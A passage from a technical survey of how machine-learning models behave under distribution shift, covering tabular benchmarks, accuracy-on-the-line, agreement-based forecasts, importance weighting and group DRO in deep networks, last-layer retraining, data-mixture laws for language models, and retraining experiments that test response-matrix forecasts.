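| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
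| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column describes the fit across all the model configurations and matters for the rival forecast discussed below.

These results suggest that large drops are hard to forecast from inputs alone, at least with tabular data. But the 169 pairs exclude small drops, which may have a different composition. Liu and colleagues also expect less conditional shift in images and text. A photograph usually contains most of what determines its label, whereas a census record has no information about the local economy.

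Older tabular benchmarks gave a different impression because the relation barely changed in them. A typical one has training data from white men and test data from non-white women. Liu and colleagues compared the loss on Q of a model trained on P with that of the best model trained on Q. The difference was small in five common benchmarks of this type, so retraining on Q would have reduced the loss only slightly.

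WhyShift tests five versions of DRO, all on neural networks. They were competitive in three of the seven settings and did worse in the others, and their results depended heavily on hyperparameters such as the radius. Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods, so they probably did well on Q because they fit P better. Applying methods designed for fairness or imbalanced data to a tree ensemble did not clearly improve it. In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, choosing DRO's hyperparameters with labeled data from Q notably improved its results, which supports the earlier suspicion that DRO mainly lacks information about the direction of the shift.

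The same pattern appears in image data as well as tables. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed for new domains on seven datasets. With careful tuning, ordinary training did as well as any of those methods.

Adding a missing column to the data helped more than changing the training method. Liu and colleagues looked for the people for whom the relationship between recorded features and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico. Many were college-educated workers in business, law or education, where communication matters, so the researchers suspected that language explained the difference. When they added a column for English proficiency, the drop shrank from about ten points to about two. The same column made no significant difference in South Dakota. Even when a single unrecorded variable causes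 a shift, that variable may differ from one target to another.

### Keeping only the causes

One response to conditional shift is to use only features whose relation to the outcome should stay the same, most naturally the outcome's causes. If the data include every cause and the shift doesn't change the mechanism that produces the outcome, a model based on the causes has the lowest worst-case loss, however much the features change.

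*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this rule on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to select a strict set of features that almost certainly affect the outcome, and a wider set of features that plausibly do. For diabetes, the strict set includes education, sex and former smoking. The wider set adds features such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes and also be affected by it. High blood pressure is in neither set because diabetes contributes to it.

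In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only causal features, in both the original domain and the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more between domains than that of the causal models, within the margin of error. Adding known consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Training methods designed to find stable causal relations usually did no better than standard models given one of the sets of causal features.

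The strict sets were sometimes tiny (5 of 7,491 features in a task about deaths in hospital), so their lower accuracy isn't surprising. Their failure to reduce the drop is more informative. Discarding columns can create conditional shift, as it did when Cai and colleagues removed education, and a set of five features probably omits many real causes. Nastl and Hardt conclude that their results don't contradict the theory, because its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy on Q only when the shift was strong.

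### Accuracy on the line

In those 16 tasks, the features that raised accuracy on P also raised it on Q. When this kind of pattern holds, we can predict that whichever of two models is more accurate on P will also be more accurate on Q. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that the relation is often precise enough to predict how much more accurate it will be on Q, too.

They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P. Both axes use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. This scale stretches the ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. On it, the models fall close to a straight line:

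| Shift | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images to a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet photographs to a newly collected version | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, to later years and the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

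Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so accuracy still drops, but by a predictable amount.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. There are two equally common classes, and the inputs in each form a d-dimensional bell curve with spread σ, centered at μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length one is correct with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift multiply the centers by α, move them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Then

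Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + β θ·Δ/(γσ)

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks like 1/√d because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 90% accuracy on P should have about 82% on Q, and one with 95% should have about 88%.

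As with the random weights in the third view, the shift here is predictable because its random direction has nothing to do with the model. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models picks Δ, which is the situation DRO prepares for. Unlike the random weights, this shift can produce inputs outside the training data, so a line can hold even where there are no training examples to reweight.

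The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data doesn't always hold. In one dataset, models must find tumors in tissue samples from a hospital that isn't in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also produced a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, the R² rose to 0.93.

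In WhyShift, the R² was at most 0.51 in the five settings where conditional shift dominated, and 0.75 and 0.84 in the other two. The relationship is loose, though, because taxi rides had the largest share of conditional shift but the highest R² of the five.

### Forecasting from agreement

Drawing the line requires labels from Q, but Baek and co-authors avoided this by replacing accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Measuring agreement requires no labels, and when accuracies follow a line, agreements between pairs of models tend to follow one with the same slope and intercept.

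Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of inputs from P and 80% from Q, while another pair agrees on 80% and 66%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points predicts that a model with 85% accuracy on P will have about 73% accuracy on Q. If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, so a poor fit is a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

It works only if the models make sufficiently different mistakes. This is a problem for foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks, because versions of the same model may stay very similar after a little fine-tuning. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the versions differ. The errors below are averages, as percentages of the true score:

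| Test data | Random starting values in the final layer | Different data order | Different data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Logical relations between sentences | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

With the other two methods, the models still agreed too often on Q, so the accuracy forecasts were too high. Training on different random subsets, a crude reweighting, was not enough to show how much the models' accuracy would drop.

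*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of forecasts without labels. It compares ten methods, including agreement, on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. Each method is scored by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the models' true accuracies on Q.

| Shift | Score for agreement | Methods scoring above 0.7, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.996 | 5 |
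| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.991 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 0.932 | 9 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras (Terra Incognita) | 0.422 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, a weak subgroup | −0.530 | 1 |
| Tumor tissue from a new hospital | −0.637 | 2 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the background shift was easy to forecast because it is mostly a covariate shift. The methods did badly on three datasets where Q is a subgroup that breaks a misleading pattern in the training data. In one, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, and Q consists of blond men. Models can be confident and wrong on these datasets. When Yu and colleagues tested ordinary categories of objects one at a time, the forecasts worked again, so the misleading pattern seems to explain the poor forecasts better than Q being a subgroup does.

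### Lines that reverse

A strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on P and their accuracy on all of Q can also hide large groups of examples in Q for which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups by choosing examples from Q that minimize the correlation between models' accuracy on P and their accuracy on the chosen examples. They searched with some models and tested the groups with different ones.

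On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all of Q but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of it. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain chest conditions, including those affecting the lining of the lungs. The correlation was negative on about half of Q in a dataset of online comments, but on only 6% of Q in a dataset of drawings and photographs. It stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the subsets with a negative correlation are not simply the hardest examples.

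A search like this looks for the worst case, and few real targets will consist of exactly the chosen examples. But choosing a subset is a form of reweighting, and keeping 77% of Q gives each remaining example a weight of only 1.3. By Gupta and Rothenhäusler's measure, the chest X-ray line has an s-value of at least 0.77, well above the 0.6 they treat as a sign of instability. A modest change in the mix of patients could therefore make it a mistake to choose the model with the highest accuracy on P.

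Accuracy on the line may also look more common than it is because of how researchers build benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on an unstable pattern, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, so they probably don't test for reliance on unstable patterns.

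### Recent tests on large models

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, without training them on the tasks. These models had positive correlations even on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. This isn't good evidence of robustness, because neither P nor Q was the models' training distribution, and their training data may have included both.

For language models, researchers often compare losses instead of accuracies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved versions of language models to relate the loss on general text to the loss on test questions. The points follow a curve,

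test loss ≈ K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach on the text and the questions, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing a model's size, its optimizer or even its whole architecture barely moved the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially, and merely removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it slightly.

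In image classification, *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models lose less accuracy under shift, but the number of parameters explained none of the improvement after controlling for accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on P is a hard baseline to beat, and a plausible predictor such as model size can add nothing to it.

Predicting loss is also different from predicting accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked a model's perplexity during training. Perplexity rises with a language model's loss. On familiar data, perplexity and a measure of accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so either could stand in for the other. On shifted data, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Later checkpoints had become more confident, which raises the loss on every wrong answer even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. Derivatives usually forecast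 a loss, so accuracy could improve even when they correctly forecast that the loss will rise.

### Does a derivative beat the line?

None of these studies compares the line with influence functions, susceptibilities or any other measure of how a model responds to reweighting. None of the ten methods in *ODP-Bench* uses such a measure, and Yu and colleagues excluded methods that require additional training. Accuracy on P and agreement have a track record, over thousands of models, of predicting how accurate an existing model will be on Q, while derivatives don't yet have one.

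Derivatives are more likely to be useful for predicting the effect of a new mix of data, which a derivative with respect to the mix directly attempts. A line fitted to existing models describes models trained on the same distribution. Miller and colleagues found that training on a random part of the data doesn't change the line, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that different pretraining data produce a different curve. A developer therefore can't use the line to predict what a new mix would do.

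A fair comparison would give every method the same labeled examples from P and unlabeled inputs from Q. A researcher could use the inputs to estimate density ratios, compute each model's first-order response to that reweighting, and check whether the response improves on a forecast from accuracy on P alone. The tumor dataset would be a good place to test whether these derivatives can identify which of the models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals would fall to chance on the new one. The line can't separate those models, because it predicts the same accuracy on Q for any two models with equal accuracy on P.

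Researchers could also measure directly how much of each real shift is a reweighting. They would train a classifier to distinguish P from Q using both inputs and outcomes, then convert its probabilities into the weight each example from Q would need. If nearly all the weights were modest, Q would be close to a reweighting of P, even where the relation between input and outcome had changed. In the hospital example, this method would separate the younger patients, whose weights are all below 1.2, from the 30% who are over 80 and have no finite weight.

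WhyShift's datasets would suit this test because they have few columns and have labels on both sides of the shift. Images are harder because a classifier could recognize the second hospital's scanner from faint noise in the pixels. Every image from that hospital would then seem to need an enormous weight, even if the noise made no difference to the diagnosis. The researcher would first have to decide which image features count, and the answer would depend on that choice.

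## Whether reweighted training changes what deep networks do under shift

When a shift is a pure reweighting and the developer knows the weights, the standard remedy is importance weighting, which trains the model on examples weighted by their density ratios. This works for the straight line in the two-group example, where the weights determine the compromise between the groups. A deep network can often fit every training example, so it may not have to compromise.

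In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labeled as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs the weights had no clear relation to that share.

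The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted versions gave a test image the same label, while 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed did so. (The comparison is a little uneven, because each of the 17 labels was a majority vote over nine seeds.)

Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of the weights on training examples fade when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so many networks in use probably stopped training while the weights still affected their predictions.

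Deleting images of one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, and upweighting the remaining images of that class didn't undo it. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the example weights' influence, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

### Why the weights lose their effect

A classifier with two training examples is enough to show the mechanism. One example is positive and has x = 1, and the other is negative and has x = −1. The model computes a score ax + b and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Once both examples are well on the correct side, the logistic loss of each is close to an exponential. If the positive example has weight ρ, the total is about

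ρ·exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))

Raising a always lowers this total, so gradient descent keeps raising it. Meanwhile, b settles at half the logarithm of ρ, which is 2.77 for a weight of 256. The boundary between the two predictions is at x = −b/a:

| a | Boundary with equal weights | Boundary with ρ = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.03 |

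The boundary moves back to the midpoint, which is as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. Earlier theory had shown that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent converge to this maximum-margin boundary whenever some linear boundary classifies every training example correctly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, used this result to explain why importance weights lose their effect. Convergence is very slow, though. In the example, a grows with the logarithm of training time, so reaching a = 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching a = 10.

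*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to any method that minimizes a weighted average of training losses, even if the weights change during training. Such methods include most forms of DRO, because an adversary limited to the training examples can only reweight them.

Their proof for squared error considers a linear model with more parameters than examples and linearly independent training inputs. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the sizes of those multiples. From a given starting point, exactly one parameter setting reachable this way fits every example. So if the training loss goes to zero, every choice of weights leads to the same model. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks, which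 behave almost like linear models during training.

The theorems also indicate when weights should matter:

- **Zero weights.** The results require weights that settle at positive values. A weight of zero removes the example, which can change the final model.
- **Strong regularization.** A penalty on the parameters helps only if it stops the model from fitting the data. In the squared-error case, if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by an amount of order √ε at most.
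- **Early stopping.** The results describe where training ends up, so they don't apply to a network that stops well before then.
- **A different loss.** With a loss that falls like one over the margin instead of exponentially, gradient descent in the two-example classifier would keep the boundary near −0.73 for ρ = 256, however long training lasted.

Recent work supports the theory's account of the solution that training converges toward, but suggests that real networks often stop training long before they reach it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layers of image and text classifiers. Those layers had not converged to the maximum-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of steps.

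In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain what the weights do early in training. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

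In their simplified model of such a network, learning to tell the rare classes apart takes √R times as long as learning to tell the common ones apart, where a common class has R times as many examples as a rare one. Weighting each class in proportion to one over the square root of its frequency makes the two times equal. The final outputs are the same with or without these weights, so the benefit for rare classes comes from stopping early.

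### Group DRO needs strong regularization

Group DRO applies the robust approach to labeled groups, such as each combination of hair color and gender in a set of photographs. If L_g is the average training loss in group g, it minimizes

max over g of L_g(w)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a way to do this for large networks. Always training on the currently worst group can be unstable, so their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes it gradually. For each example it draws, from group g, it makes two updates:

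q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss), then rescale all the weights to add up to one

w ← w − (step size) · q_g · ∇loss

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After 50 updates for each group, the first has 98% of the weight. But if the network fits both groups almost perfectly, both losses are close to zero and the weights hardly change.

They tested the method on two image datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background usually matches the type of bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

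| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

In the first row, every network classified at least 99.9% of its worst group's training images correctly. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA, as the theory predicts. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods performed similarly in this setting, but group DRO was almost 17 points better on Waterbirds. Fitting the training data therefore doesn't always completely cancel the effect of the weights.

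The strong penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size and kept the networks from fitting every training image, so the weights determined which images the networks got wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty alone greatly lowered the worst group's accuracy, so the improvement came from combining it with the weights. Group DRO's average test accuracy was only about one point below that of ordinary training with standard regularization.

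Fixed weights can also work. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method and found that sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, worst-group accuracy was only 64.8% with equal sampling, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

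### Balancing the groups

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two simpler methods. Reweighting draws examples from every group equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. These are averages over the four datasets:

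| Method | Worst-group accuracy after full tuning | With weak regularization and no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

Without strong regularization or early stopping, reweighting was only 2.3 points better than ordinary training, while subsampling was 13.2 points better. This fits the theory, because subsampling removes examples that would otherwise help determine the boundary. Group DRO's lead after full tuning came mostly from MultiNLI. On the other datasets, the three methods that used group labels performed about equally well.

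Ordinary training also did much better here than in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues with standard regularization, reaching 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA compared with 41.1%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned it extensively and chose the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method they tested lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy. Knowing the groups when choosing a model can therefore matter more than weighting them during training.

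### Features that the network learns but hardly uses

A network can fail on a rare group because it never learned the relevant features or because its final layer gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated these explanations in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training a network normally, freezing everything except the final layer, and training a new final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

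| Dataset | Ordinary training | New final layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The frozen layers must already have contained most of the information needed to classify the worst group. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

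This result complicates the argument that reweighting can't reveal what lies outside the support. As in CoinRun, no weighting of the training data could separate the intended rule ("look at the bird") from the misleading one ("look at the background"). But the network had learned to recognize the bird, and a developer could use that ability given a few images from outside the training set.

Pretraining on ImageNet photographs gave that network an advantage, but networks without it sometimes learned the harder feature too. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. Even when the digit always predicted the label, they could recover the harder feature from the trained network if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

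Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same method to find the source of group DRO's gains. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining each network's final layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across their datasets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training after this retraining. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the final layer uses features that ordinary training also learns.

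Later studies have qualified this. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that models could still rely on misleading features in medical data after last-layer retraining. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected this problem better than last-layer retraining, probably because it can change every layer.

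Hill and colleagues looked into earlier reports that retraining the final layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the balance of both sets and found that retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced. The apparent exceptions had balanced the data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong.

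Weights can have a lasting effect at this stage because the final layer has relatively few parameters and often can't fit all the held-out examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class in this situation. They assumed squared error and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. Let r be the rare class's share of the data, c the common class's share, and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

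c/r + (c/r − 1) · δ/(2r − δ)

With plenty of data, δ is close to zero and the best weight is close to the usual ratio c/r. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the ratio is 4 but the best weight is 7. When the class centers are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give a worst-class error of 9.4% without weights, 9.1% with subsampling and 5.5% with a weight of 7. This revises the earlier preference for subsampling, which wastes data when the model can't fit all of it. If δ reaches 0.4 in this example, no finite weight can equalize the two classes' errors.

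Researchers are still developing importance weighting for whole networks. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-estimate the weights throughout training and report strong performance on large modern datasets. This needn't contradict the theory, because importance weights that change during training can affect a network that hasn't converged, and any weight that falls to zero removes its example from training.

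### Language models and their data mixtures

Language models seldom fit their pretraining data exactly, because most text can continue in more than one way. Suppose a word follows a context 90% of the time in code and 20% of the time in books, and the context doesn't show which kind of text it is. If code makes up a share s of the data, the best estimate of the word's probability is 0.2 + 0.7s, and more training can't remove the dependence on s. When the context does show the kind of text, a model can learn both patterns, but learning one may still leave less capacity and training time for the other.

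Developers therefore expect the mixture to matter and try to forecast its effects from small training runs. DoReMi, a 2023 method described in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), trains a small "proxy" model with group DRO, treating each domain as a group. To keep the least predictable text from taking all the weight, it compares the proxy's loss on each domain with a reference model's loss on the same domain. The domain weights are then averaged and used as the large model's mixture. DoReMi relies on the assumption that a mixture chosen with a small model will suit a large one, but it doesn't predict any particular loss.

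Data mixing laws do predict losses. One common form is the exponential formula that Dai and Zheng review. For a single domain with share s, it is

loss = A + B · exp(t·s)

Suppose three small runs with shares of 0%, 25% and 50% have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25 on that domain. These values give A = 2, B = 1 and t = −2.77, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.06 at 100%. A first-order forecast from 0% would predict 0.23. The formula does better in this example because the runs are spread along the path and show how the loss curves. But a smooth formula can miss a threshold at which a model suddenly starts to acquire certain knowledge.

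RegMix, from 2024, makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the curve. As *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains, RegMix draws many random mixtures, trains a small model on each and records the quantity to optimize. It then fits a regression that predicts this quantity from the mixture shares, applies it to many simulated mixtures, and picks the one with the best predicted result. Only the ranking of mixtures has to carry over to the large model, so the predicted values can be wrong.

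Recent results give the approach limited support. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the losses recorded throughout the small runs, not just the final ones, so it can change the mixture during training. With a one-billion-parameter model, it consistently outperformed RegMix and DoReMi across 13 downstream tasks. It beat RegMix even with 128 small models, a quarter of RegMix's budget for small runs.

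The ranking doesn't always carry over. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small runs tend to be inaccurate for harder skills such as mathematics and code, because the models don't train enough to acquire them. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best mixture changes with model size. Larger models do best with a higher share of knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code, so the paper argues for including model size in the forecast.

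Forecasts for domains outside the mixture have less support. A developer can fit the same regression to the small models' losses on any text, including text from a domain that none of them trained on. But the comparisons on downstream tasks show only that the chosen mixture worked well, which can happen even if the predicted losses are far off. To test the forecasts directly, researchers could exclude one domain, such as court opinions, from every mixture, fit the regression to the small models' losses on that domain, and compare its forecast with the large model's loss.

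### A zero response is not evidence of robustness

A zero response to reweighting can mislead, because a network that shows one may still do badly on a different mix of people. At convergence with standard regularization, changing the group weights left the CelebA network's worst-group accuracy at 41.1%. Its average accuracy was about 95%, but it would be right only 41.1% of the time on a target distribution made up entirely of its worst group.

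The response was zero because the network already fitted its training photographs, including those of blond men. Influence functions have the same weakness, since an example's influence shrinks with its residual. The network gets many new photographs of blond men wrong, so their residuals are large, and a developer can learn more by measuring the response to held-out examples. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the final layer on held-out data worked significantly better than retraining it on reused training data.

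A near-zero response is more informative when the training loss on the reweighted examples is well above zero, as it usually is in language models. Reweighting could then have changed the model, so a near-zero response suggests that this change in the mix has little effect on what the model learns. A larger change could still cross a threshold and have an effect.

A zero response sometimes goes with real robustness. In the two-group example, a line with an intercept doesn't respond to the weights because it fits both groups perfectly. The CelebA network also fitted every group in training, but its fit didn't carry over to new examples from the worst group. A developer who knows which groups to check can tell these two cases apart by measuring held-out accuracy in each group, without computing any derivatives.

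## Forecasts checked by retraining

The most direct way to test a first-order response is to change the data based on it, retrain, and check the new model's behavior. Several groups did this in 2026, and most looked at behavior beyond the training data.

Some of their forecasts give only the direction of a change, such as whether a behavior will become more or less common. Others rank training examples by how much they affect the behavior. The hardest forecasts to make give the size of the change, such as a three-point rise in accuracy.

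### From a desired change to example weights

Patterning inverts the response matrix, so the developer chooses a change in the observables and solves for the example weights. Let χ have a row for each observable and a column for each training example, and let s list the changes in weight. Up to a constant, the forecast change in the observables is

dμ = χs

A dataset usually has far more examples than the developer has observables, so many choices of s produce the same dμ. *Patterning* uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ, which picks the s with the smallest sum of squares. If no row of χ is a combination of the others, this is

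s = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

Suppose a developer has three training examples and wants to lower a model's loss on hard questions by 1 without changing its loss on easy ones.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the loss on easy questions | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Response of the loss on hard questions | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Change in weight from the formula | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |

Giving example 2 more weight lowers the loss on hard questions but raises it on easy ones. Giving example 3 less weight cancels that rise and lowers the loss on hard questions further. Each row sums to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights would have no effect, and the formula leaves such changes out.

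The calculation becomes unreliable when two observables respond almost identically to every example. Changing one without the other then requires very large changes to the examples' weights, which amplify errors in the measured responses. Elliott and Murfet warn that a good estimate of χ can still give a poor estimate of its pseudo-inverse.

### Circuits, parentheses and percolation

*Patterning* first applied this to the small transformer from *Structural Inference*, in which one component of the response matrix separated the induction circuit from the other attention heads. When the target is to strengthen or weaken that component, the pseudo-inverse gives weights proportional to the matching pattern in the data, so tokens that continue a repeated sequence get more or less weight.

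The researchers multiplied the loss on the most strongly matching tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting. With a weight of 0, the heads that complete repeated sequences hardly formed. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier, and models often had three of them, compared with one or two in ordinary training. Both changes went in the predicted direction, although anyone who knew what these heads do could have guessed that. The experiment also measured only the heads themselves, not how the models behaved on unfamiliar text.

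The parentheses experiment is closer to a test of generalization. Small transformers are trained to tell whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested, as "(())" is. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the parentheses, so only its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

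Since both rules fit the data perfectly, the loss gap in the formula for the odds between two solutions is zero, and only the complexity gap is left. The researchers looked for training strings whose extra weight would raise the complexity of one solution more than the other. They measured responses in 30 models that ranged from counting to checking the nesting, and found two useful types of string:

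- **"Almost nested" strings** are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. They should make the nesting solution more complex and so favor counting.
- **"Almost equal" strings** have one pair too many of either kind, and for most of their length the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones. They should make the counting solution more complex and so favor nesting.

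They then generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data and trained 100 models on each dataset. If a model counts, it scores close to zero on the omitted strings.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both forecasts got the sign right. This result is the best reply so far to the argument that reweighting can't choose between rules that agree on every training example. Both rules classify all the added strings correctly, yet adding them changed which rule the models learned. The argument is correct that the training loss can't separate the two rules, but training can still favor one, and the mix of data affects which.

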